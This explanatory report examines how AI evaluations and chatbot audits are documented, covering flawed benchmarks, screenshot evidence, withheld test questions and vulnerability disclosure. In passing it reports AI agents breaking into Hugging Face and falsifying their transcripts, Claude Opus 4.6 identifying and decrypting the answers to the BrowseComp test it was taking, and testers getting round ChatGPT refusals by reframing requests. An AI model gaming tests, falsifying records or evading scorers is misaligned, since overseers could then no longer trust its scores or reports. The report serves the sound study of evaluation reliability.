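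Reading the code and reading the run logs can reveal the same faults. The questions inside τ-bench's example agent were in public code, but Kapoor and colleagues discovered them only through the logs, after paying for the runs. Mohl and colleagues cite an experiment on another test, ScienceAgentBench, in which an automated auditor's detection rate rose from 83.3 per cent when it read the code to 91.7 per cent when it also received full transcripts.

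The average τ-bench score rose from 20.8 per cent to 40.0 per cent when Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 of the 50 tasks, so the models must have averaged only about 1.6 per cent on the removed tasks. These scores count a task only if the agent would succeed five times in a row. The researchers looked for faults in tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse. This is a sensible way to find tasks that are unfairly hard, but it will tend to miss tasks that are too easy, such as those an agent can pass by doing nothing, so the true score on a fully repaired test could be lower than 40 per cent.

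Removing many doubtful tasks does not always change the overall result much. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, before and after removing doubtful ones. One leading system had solved 394 of the 500 original tasks (78.8 per cent) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7 per cent). A reader comparing that system with a much weaker one would have reached the same conclusion from either version.

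### Whether open code is worth much

A sceptic could cite all this as a reason not to rely on open code. Rerunning a flawed test reproduces its flaws, so everyone who reran τ-bench got the same misleading score, and their agreement made it look more reliable. Very few people rerun tests anyway. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which repeats an earlier study of how well AI reviews software, reports a literature search that found nobody who had rerun the earlier study's filtering code.

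When someone reruns published evaluation code and gets the same score, that is evidence that the evaluator reported the number honestly and that the software works on another machine. It is very little evidence that the test measures what its name suggests, even if the result is described as "reproducible" in a system card.

What others still cannot check matters less than it seems, because the most damaging faults were found without faithful reruns. Zhu and colleagues used an agent that does nothing, which incurs no model fees, and closely inspected an archive file. Masters and colleagues reexamined public records of other people's experiments and found that, in one collection of safety tests, 20.6 per cent of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. Neither finding required access to the newest model, and one team's discovery is useful to everyone who relies on the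 test.

A rerun can also fail because of an error in the new setup, so a failure does not prove the original wrong. The code-review researchers first tried their procedure on 5 per cent of the tasks and found that a wrong function name in their own setup had caused every program from one dataset to be marked as impossible to load. Without this trial, they might have blamed the original study.

Published code helps only if somebody examines it, and that is becoming easier. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Expert review and independent fault reports supported its accuracy, but the figure comes from an automated search, and other results suggest caution. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built flagged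 almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, probably because that test requires breaking in. Their scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 93 per cent of the transcripts in which human graders saw a risk of guessing, but only 25 per cent of those with an unclear answer format. Kirgis and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. That seems true of a leaked answer but less true of an ambiguous instruction, where people also disagree.

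A more basic limit, Mohl and colleagues point out, is that scanning transcripts cannot find faults that leave no trace in them, such as an error in the scorer. If an evaluator publishes transcripts without the scorer, readers can see what the model did but cannot check whether the score was fair, while publishing only the code lets them check the scoring but not see what the model did. Knowing how many runs crashed or never finished would help in both cases, but most developers of test software leave this out. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories and found none that reported this number next to the score. Some counted crashes as failures by the model and others dropped them, so an unreliable server could make a model look either incompetent or better than it is.

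Outsiders cannot inspect private tests, so there is no evidence that these are more reliable than open ones, despite the number of faults found in open tests. Evaluators also make mistakes in their own software. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring error in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, that led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reported the error itself, and few outsiders could have noticed it otherwise.

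Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to logs that are unsafe to publish. They also want a public list of known faults for each test, partly because they discovered after finishing their work on τ-bench that another team had already reported many of the same errors. The Inspect Evals register would be an obvious place for this list, since its maintainers already plan to show the results of quality checks beside each test. Someone reading a score in a system card could then look up the test and see what others had found wrong with it.

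## Screenshots and saved answers in audits of consumer chatbots

Evaluation code usually sends prompts to a model through its API, the interface for other software. Most people use a product such as the ChatGPT app, where the company may have added hidden instructions, filters, web search, a memory of earlier chats or an automatic switch to another model. A test through the API can miss these additions, so auditors of consumer products often open an ordinary account, ask questions as a customer would, and save what appears on the screen.

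A screenshot also shows how an answer appeared to the user. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned researchers posing as teenagers about risky activity and then gave them detailed plans for it. A reader who sees only the plan will judge ChatGPT more harshly than one who also sees the warning, and the warning's position and size may also affect that judgment.

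Auditors who use ordinary accounts don't need a contract, so the company has no right to review or redact their reports. They also have no access to non-public information, so their work is not an audit in the strict sense that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditors alone decide what to publish, and readers must rely on whatever part of the record they release.

### News answers from four assistants

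*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers did not choose them to provoke errors. The Finnish broadcaster took part in two languages, so there were 2,760 possible answers (23 sets × 30 questions × 4 assistants). Journalists rated 2,709 of them.

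The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They checked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context, and called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader or do comparable damage. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with about 34 per cent for the other three assistants combined.

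Each broadcaster then checked whether the significant problems its journalists had reported were real and correctly classified. This would catch false alarms, but apart from a check on sourcing, it would not catch problems the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how assistants treated their own journalism and want more control over its use.

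The test conditions differed slightly from normal use. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites stopped doing so for the test. An ordinary user who asks the same question might get an answer based on other sources, with more or fewer mistakes.

The EBU and BBC published the wording of the request, ten example questions, and the number of ratings of each kind for each assistant. A reader can add up the significant sourcing problems (483 for Gemini, 160 for ChatGPT, 104 for Copilot and 101 for Perplexity) and confirm that they affected 848 of 2,709 answers, or 31 per cent. The report does not include the full set of answers, so nobody outside the project can check whether the journalists rated them fairly.

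The answers it does show are redrawn illustrations, many of them translated, with the date and the broadcaster's name. Readers can't see the original layout and have to trust the transcription, but they get the full web addresses of the sources. In one answer, Gemini cited a Radio France programme but linked to a video by The Telegraph, a British newspaper. A screenshot could easily have hidden this mistake, because screenshots often show only a small number or icon where the link is. The saved text and addresses were better evidence of sourcing problems, the most common kind in the study, than a picture would have been.

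The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* notes that Reuters had asked the four companies for comment. None seems to have published a detailed reply.

No second international round seems to have followed either. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe models such as GPT-4o, now well out of date. The BBC could compare its results with an earlier round of its own, and the share of answers in its tests with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI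 summaries above search results did worse. That test is too different from the international one to show whether the 45 per cent has fallen.

### The "Fake Friend" test of ChatGPT

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, deliberately looked for failures. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to an invented 13-year-old. They used one to ask about self-harm and suicide, another to ask about eating disorders and the third to ask about alcohol and drugs. They had 20 prompts for each account and recorded the screen for up to two hours. They often accepted ChatGPT's offers of further help, and when it refused a request, they tried saying it was for a presentation or a friend.

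In these conversations, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The researchers then sent each prompt to the API 20 times and labelled all 1,200 answers by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They classed 638 answers, or 53 per cent, as harmful.

The headline figure of 53 per cent comes from the API, not from the app that teenagers use. O'Brien and Ortutay of the Associated Press report that CCDH classed more than half of the 1,200 answers as dangerous, but they do not mention the API.

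The figure also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful answers through the API. Of the 720 answers to those 36 prompts (20 each), 638, or 89 per cent, were harmful. The other 24 prompts produced no harmful answers in 480 tries. If CCDH had chosen more prompts like those 24, the headline figure would have been much lower, although ChatGPT would have been no safer.

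At least nine prompts must have produced a harmful answer in the app but none in 20 tries through the API. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions may make ChatGPT more compliant in the app. Even without such instructions, the difference could arise because CCDH's researchers could argue with refusals in the app and were continuing conversations that had already turned to dangerous subjects. The published counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but the recordings might be.

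CCDH published all 60 prompts, the API settings, its counts and many extracts from the conversations. The report does not include the recordings or the full set of 1,200 answers. The AP reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, which is good evidence that the extracts are genuine. The AP disclosed a licensing agreement with OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to favour CCDH.

OpenAI responded that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations, but did not directly address the findings. In October 2025, CCDH published a comparison of 120 answers from each of two models. GPT-5 had given harmful answers 53 per cent of the time and the older GPT-4o 43 per cent. OpenAI's response was more specific this time. According to Futurism, it objected that CCDH had used the API instead of the chatbot, and that the test did not reflect improvements from early October.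 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an October 3 change to ChatGPT's default model and estimates that it cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

The objection about the API is fair, but it does not apply to CCDH's tests in the app. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT on September 16, 2025, using an account registered to an invented 13-year-old in Ireland. They reported the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI and received one reply in two weeks. CCDH published the date, the account settings and four example answers, with the harmful passages removed. Removing them was responsible, but readers can see only ChatGPT's cautious introductions and have to rely on CCDH's judgment of the rest.

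CCDH has since used the same approach on other products. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025 using accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and that eight would help plan violence.

### What one screenshot can support

A genuine screenshot shows that a product displayed certain words in a certain layout at least once. This is enough to prove some violations. For example, OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to encourage self-harm, and a single screenshot can prove that a model broke this rule. A screenshot can also prove that a warning was missing from the visible part of an answer.

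Most other claims need more evidence, because a screenshot leaves several questions open:

- Earlier messages may have changed the answer. If somebody has told ChatGPT that a request is for a presentation, a picture that starts just after that message makes the answer look less provoked than it was.
- The account may remember past chats, or its owner may have told the chatbot to play a character in every conversation.
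- The company's hidden instructions do not appear on the screen.
- The model version may be unknown even to the person who took the screenshot. EBU and BBC could name the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but for Copilot and Perplexity they could only write "default".
- The person may have tried once or a thousand times before getting this answer.
- The picture may be fake. Anybody can change the text of a web page in their own browser and then take a real screenshot of it, without any image-editing software.

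Without a date, a correct answer can look like a mistake. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in an answer to the Finnish broadcaster. He had died on April 21, so the answer was wrong, but it would have been right six weeks earlier. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer, so readers can see that mistake without a date stamp.

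### How often a fault occurs

The number of tries matters most when somebody uses a screenshot to argue that a fault is common. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time. A tester who makes 100 independent tries has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing the fault at least once, and can then publish a screenshot of it.

Suppose another chatbot gives a dangerous answer half the time. Somebody who tries it three times has an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting the same screenshot. One chatbot fails 25 times as often as the other, but the screenshots would look identical, and a reader who does not know the number of tries cannot tell which chatbot a screenshot came from.

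A count of dangerous answers over repeated tries is much more informative than a single screenshot. If the tester reports two dangerous answers in 100 tries, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes a chatbot that fails half the time. A low rate can still be serious. At 2 per cent, 20,000 people would get a dangerous answer if a million asked the question.

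CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o shows why auditors need many answers to tell whether one model gives harmful answers more often than another. GPT-5's rate was nine percentage points higher, but even if all the answers were independent, that gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The counts are much better evidence that both models often gave harmful answers to these prompts than that GPT-5 was worse.

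The EBU and BBC study gives a good measure of how often assistants give faulty answers overall, but each broadcaster asked each assistant each question only once per language. A single wrong answer from Copilot to a Dutch question does not show how often Copilot gets that question wrong. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the title of the first report on chatbots by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, suggests that answers can change from day to day. They can also change with the wording of the question, which the EBU and BBC list as a separate fault in a guide they published with the study.

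### Better records and their limits

Auditors can fill many of the gaps a screenshot leaves by keeping other records with it. These records make it easier to establish what happened at the time, but unlike rerunning published code, they cannot show whether the product would give the same answer today.

| Record | What it adds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full export of the conversation | Earlier messages, and often the times | Whoever holds the file can edit it; it usually leaves out the company's hidden instructions |
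| Shared link to the conversation | A copy on the company's own website, which is much harder to fake | The company or the account holder can remove it; it may leave out the account's memory and settings |
| Time and version stamps | Which product and which facts the answer belongs to | An auditor can write down a false date; a company can change a model without changing its name |
| Repeated trials with counts | How often a fault occurs | Somebody has to rate every answer; the result holds only for these prompts and this period |
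| Archived copy of a shared link | Evidence that survives if the original disappears | The archive may fail to capture the page, or may later agree to delete it |
| Digitally signed file | Proof that nobody has changed the file since a particular person or company signed it | A signature on a fake screenshot proves only that the fake has not changed |

A shared link that an independent archive copies on the same day is probably the best way for an ordinary user to show that a saved answer is authentic. The link shows that the text came from the company's website, and the archived copy preserves the evidence if the company takes the page down. Neither shows how many other conversations the auditor had and did not share, so the auditor still has to report the number of tries.

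Signatures would be more useful if the company signed each answer as the chatbot produced it. Anyone could then check that a saved answer was authentic without trusting the person who saved it. Companies have little reason to offer this because it would help users prove embarrassing mistakes, although it would also help companies expose fakes. Even a signed record can mislead if it contained false material before it was signed. During the Hugging Face break-in, for example, agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

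More complete records also reveal more about people. CCDH invented its teenagers, so their conversations exposed nobody's private life. But a new test account may not show how a chatbot treats somebody who has confided in it for a year. That evidence has to come from real users or their families. Exporting a whole account to document one disputed answer could reveal years of questions about health, money and relatives who never agreed to appear in a report.

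Instead of publishing the full record, an auditor could publish only the relevant part and let a trusted outsider read the rest. The auditor could also publish a hash of the full file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anybody alters the file. A court or regulator that later obtained the file could use the hash to confirm that the auditor had the same file when the hash was published. The hash would not prove that the conversation was genuine, but it would stop either side from changing the record unnoticed after a dispute began.

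## Test questions and attack material that evaluators keep private

Companies' redactions often protect trade secrets, but evaluators also withhold material even when no company asks them to. Some of it would stop working as a test if it became public, and some could help people do harm. How long it should stay private depends on the reason. An evaluator has to keep a set of arithmetic questions secret for as long as it is in use, even though the questions endanger nobody. The details of a software flaw are dangerous at first but mostly harmless once everyone has installed the fix.

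### How publication spoils a test

Developers collect so much training text from the web that a published test can end up in it by accident. A model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. This leak, known as contamination, makes the score a poor guide to how the model will handle new questions.

As a precaution, evaluators can put a canary string, a random sequence of characters, into every file of a test. A developer can then search its training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly seen one of those files. But the precaution depends on developers searching for the string, and somebody who copies a few questions into a forum post will probably leave it out, so a model that cannot complete the string may still have memorised the answers.

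A stronger precaution is a held-out set, a part of the test that the evaluator never publishes. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the held-out ones, contamination is a likely cause. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends held-out sets in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the Canadian government department ISED, but describes how much to withhold as an open question. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions patterned on the published ones, which may also raise its score on the held-out questions. The comparison would then show no large gap, even though the test had lost much of its value. The post therefore concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions will substantially reduce the risk.

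### What AILuminate keeps secret

The industry consortium MLCommons withholds half the prompts in AILuminate, its set of safety tests. The main test checks how a chat system responds to prompts that invite a harmful answer, and covers 12 kinds of hazard. For each language, MLCommons lists 12,000 private prompts for the official test and 12,000 practice prompts. It describes the practice prompts as public, but has released only a tenth of them under an open licence and offers the rest on request.

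Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a practice set and an official set. If the split was random, a system should do about equally well on both. Suppose a system gives unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the practice prompts and 4 per cent of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the gap is about nine standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. The developer has probably trained the system on the practice prompts or on something very like them.

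A company whose system takes the official test receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. The grades compare the system with a reference system. If the reference gave 240 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 prompts, a system with 120 to 360 would be "Good" and one with more than 720 would be "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 12 unacceptable answers. The company can learn from its grades that the system handles one hazard badly, but not which prompts it failed. It therefore has to improve the system's behaviour more generally, because it can't just teach the system the right responses to those prompts.

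When a model runs on its developer's servers, however, an evaluator has to send the secret prompts there, and the developer could store them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would struggle to detect a breach. If the model is downloadable, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running its own copy.

Secret prompts are also harder to check for mistakes. Outsiders found the faults in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer because they could inspect those tests. AILuminate's practice set partly makes up for this, because its prompts come from the same suppliers as the secret ones and probably contain similar faults, which anyone with access to the set can look for.

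### Models that go looking for the test

Keeping a test out of the training data is no longer enough, because a model with web access can look for it during the evaluation. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information online. The model inferred that it was probably being tested, identified the test, and obtained the answers. The answers were encrypted, but everything needed to decrypt them was public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. Such encryption keeps answers out of training data reasonably well but does little to stop a model that tries to decrypt them.

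The effect on the scores was small. In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong after an improved check found unintended solutions, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For a multi-agent version, the check flagged 11 such solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The original score was therefore hardly misleading, but readers could not have known that without Anthropic's search of its own records.

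A test can also leak through a description of how it works. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misread the paper describing their test and planned around a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 15 per cent of the assignments the main coordinating agent gave out were about ways to manipulate transcripts.

Evaluators would do better to publish their scoring rules than to withhold them, and to build a scorer that a model cannot cheat even if it knows the rules. Readers need the rules to judge a score, and the agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they did not know how the scorer worked. Test questions are different, because a question stops being useful once the model has seen the answer, however it is designed.

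### Maximum transparency with selective disclosure

The Canadian institute's general rule is to publish as much as possible and make deliberate exceptions. The UK AISI's overview, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency". Evaluators should always publish the purpose of the test, what it measures and how, the model version and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

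The exceptions to publication are datasets with dangerous content, attack techniques that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in models' training data. Evaluators who withhold a dangerous dataset should still explain how they made and validated it. They can also describe its contents in general terms and perhaps include invented examples that show the format without revealing the real material.

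How much detail to share also depends on the audience. For a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, ISED suggests sending the method securely to the developer or a government AI safety institute, and giving the public a description too general to reveal the prompts. Writing such a description is difficult because details that are harmless individually may reveal the method when combined.

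The institute leaves individual cases to the evaluator's judgement. This invites too much caution, because nobody blames an evaluator for avoiding a risk by staying silent. Most cases depend on what the material would add to what is already public, whether anybody can fix the flaw, and who needs the details to check the finding.

Suppose an evaluator finds an unknown flaw in a widely used web server. Publishing the details immediately would be reckless because attackers would learn a lot from them. But the maintainers of its code need the full details to fix the flaw. Once users have installed the fix, attackers gain little from the details, while other researchers can use them to confirm that the flaw was real and look for similar ones. The case for secrecy therefore weakens over time, and the evaluator should normally publish everything eventually.

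Suppose an evaluator has written 100 questions about a dangerous biological procedure, and a model answers 70 correctly. Many of the individual facts may be in textbooks, but a set that gathers the hardest steps and gives the right answers could still save somebody a lot of work. The developer can train the model to refuse such questions, but the answers would remain just as useful to a person who already has them, so delaying publication by 90 days would not reduce this risk. Other biologists have to see the questions to check whether they are sound, but a few vetted experts can do that. The public needs only the score, the number of questions, the results of human experts and an account of how the evaluator wrote the test.

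Evaluators may need to delay publishing even the score for a short time, because a malicious user could use it to choose which model to try. Once the developer has added safeguards, the evaluator can publish the score.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The best-documented case of withheld attack material is Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software. In April 2026, the company launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important programs. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and privately reports what it finds to the maintainers.

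Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for this work listed 37,966 candidate flaws as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent directly to maintainers without this outside review. It knew of patches for 629 flaws.

The dashboard includes a ledger with 7,349 entries. Each has a hash of the full text of the finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what else readers can see at each stage:

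| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic reports the flaw | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it reports the flaw | Also the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings |
| After the disclosure deadline | Also the project, the type of flaw and normally the text behind the hash |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts the rest: 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. With the 217 fixed entries, the total is 7,349.

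The count is correct, but it makes the maintainers look slower than they were. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that the 217 are only those of the 629 patched flaws that the ledger labels "fixed". Anthropic's glossary does not explain why the other 412 lack the label. The choice of figure matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck reports only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November. But the dashboard's total in September was 421 patched flaws, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so by that measure there were 208 more. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of the harsh tone.)

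Some of the confusion comes from the terms "disclosed" and "made public". Openwall (2026) noted on its security mailing list in May that "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard means that the maintainers know about a flaw, not that the public does. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", though most contain little more than a hash, a date and a severity.

Even by the more generous count, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Publishing details of the rest immediately would have exposed users of hundreds of programs to attacks they could not yet prevent, so Anthropic has a strong case for withholding them. The case is much weaker for the many flaws that Anthropic says it has confirmed but lacks the capacity to report. It may be sensible to keep these from the public, but users gain no protection when the maintainers, the only people who can fix the flaws,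 don't know about them either.

Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human review as the bottleneck. Maintainers can now ask for unreviewed reports, which reach them sooner but leave them to sort out the false alarms.

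The published part of the ledger lets outsiders check some of Anthropic's claims. Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of these flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. Outsiders cannot check the 94.2 per cent confirmation rate in the same way. That rate covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix.

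The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 Anthropic reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck links those reports to the new scanning service, whose findings do not have to go through outside review. The rejections therefore do not directly contradict the 94.2 per cent rate, but they suggest that it would be much lower for unreviewed findings.

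### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more when their unreleased models helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies say their researchers found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them to the US government. They say the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

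The answers to the three questions support keeping the methods secret for now. The methods would presumably add a lot to what attackers know. Nobody can patch the mathematics, but organisations can switch to the newer standards, which takes far longer than installing a software update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems and now hope to finish in the first half of 2027. Many smaller organisations will probably need longer.

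Anthropic treated another cryptographic result very differently, publishing new findings on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the proposed attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten the systems in use today. Publication therefore carried little risk and let other cryptographers examine the work.

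Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open research and attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued confidence in cryptography, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

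Her reasoning also implies that secrecy can work only for a limited time. If others can make the same discovery, withholding the methods allows time for the switch but does not remove the danger. It would therefore help to know when the companies expect to publish, but the statement gives no date.

Outsiders also have to accept that the new standards do not share the weaknesses. This is the statement's most important claim, because the government is urging everyone to move to those standards. US authorities have seen the findings and agree that there is no immediate and widespread threat. A small group of independent cryptographers could check the claim about the standards without making the methods public.

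The reason for withholding the discovery dates is less obvious. The dates would hardly help an attacker break a code, though they might tell competitors something about the companies' models. Without the dates, the public cannot judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say.

### Sharing with a second evaluator, or publishing later

When material is too sensitive to publish, a second evaluator or a government institute can examine it. The original evaluator should first publicly describe what it is withholding and why. The second body then receives the questions, the scorer and the transcripts under secure conditions, reruns part of the test or regrades a sample, and publishes its own conclusion. It should also state what it did not see. A bare endorsement would be much less useful because readers could not tell whether the second body had repeated the work or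 only read the report.

Readers still have to trust somebody, but two organisations would have to mislead them instead of one. That protection is weaker if both depend on the same company for access or money. A government may also have its own interests. For instance, an intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in cryptography may want to exploit it before others fix it.

Delayed release works best for flaws that somebody can fix. The finder reports the flaw privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details when the deadline passes, whether or not a fix is ready. Without a deadline, a software company could keep the flaw secret forever by doing nothing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* gives the software's maker or maintainer more control, because OpenAI usually publishes only after they agree, though it allows exceptions.

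AI is making long delays in disclosing software flaws harder to defend. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this policy clearly insufficient now that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. Attackers can also work out almost immediately what a fix repairs, so the additional 30 days protect hardly anyone. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the shorter deadlines apply in 2027.

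The benefit of a shorter disclosure deadline depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently. If the chance is 1 per cent a day, the cumulative chance is about 60 per cent after 90 days (1 − 0.99^90) but only 26 per cent after 30. A shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers fix flaws faster. If they are already working as fast as they can, it only reveals the flaw to everybody before it is fixed. This is a serious risk because most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are unpatched.

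Test questions can follow a similar schedule. An evaluator could replace part of a secret test each year and publish the questions it no longer uses. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the old questions, and the current ones would stay uncontaminated. This would not work for biological questions that remain dangerous after the evaluator stops using them.

### Publishing a hash first

With a cryptographic commitment, an evaluator can fix the wording of a secret text now and prove later that it has not changed. It works like this:

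1. The evaluator writes the full text and generates a long random string.
2. It puts the two together, calculates their hash and publishes only the hash, preferably somewhere it cannot alter later.
3. When it is safe to do so, it publishes the text and the random string.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches the old one, the text is the same.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the hashed text. OpenAI, for example, could have published a hash of each capability threshold that it did not share with METR. But if the text were only "The threshold is 60 per cent", an outsider could hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which hash matched. With a long random string added, the outsider would have to guess the string as well, which is practically impossible.

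Anthropic used hashes in 2026 for the flaws in its ledger. Each is a SHA-3-512 hash of a structured document that contains the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and other details. The published list of contents does not include a separate random string. Omitting one would matter less here than for a threshold, because an outsider would normally have to guess a long technical description exactly, including the punctuation, but it could matter for a finding with most of its fields empty.

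A matching hash proves that the text existed in that form when the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the text is true or show when the author wrote it. In Anthropic's ledger, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than when it calculated or first listed the hash. Anthropic has also updated the ledger in large batches. An outsider who wants to know when a hash became public therefore needs a saved copy of the page from that time.

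Someone could also abuse commitments by publishing hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later revealing only the correct one. Anthropic reduces this risk by never removing a hash from the ledger, so readers can count the entries it has not revealed. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the ledger shows only the hash and the date, so readers cannot check whether the finding was a duplicate, a mistake or something the company preferred not to discuss. An independent body with access to the withdrawn texts could check a sample of them.

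Anthropic and OpenAI did not include a hash in their statement on cryptography. If they had published the hash of a full account on December 5, they could not have changed that account later without somebody noticing. To back up the discovery dates, they would have had to publish the hash when they made the discoveries.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

People who find a flaw in ordinary software have established ways to report it, but this is much less true of flaws in AI models. People who find a flaw in a model often don't know whom to tell, because it also affects the companies that have built products on the model. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said that his own procedure was to write a paper and put it online.

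At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the system for disclosing software vulnerabilities. It would include automatic verification of reports and a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw. Such disputes are likely because people disagree far more about whether an answer is biased or harmful than about whether a program crashes.

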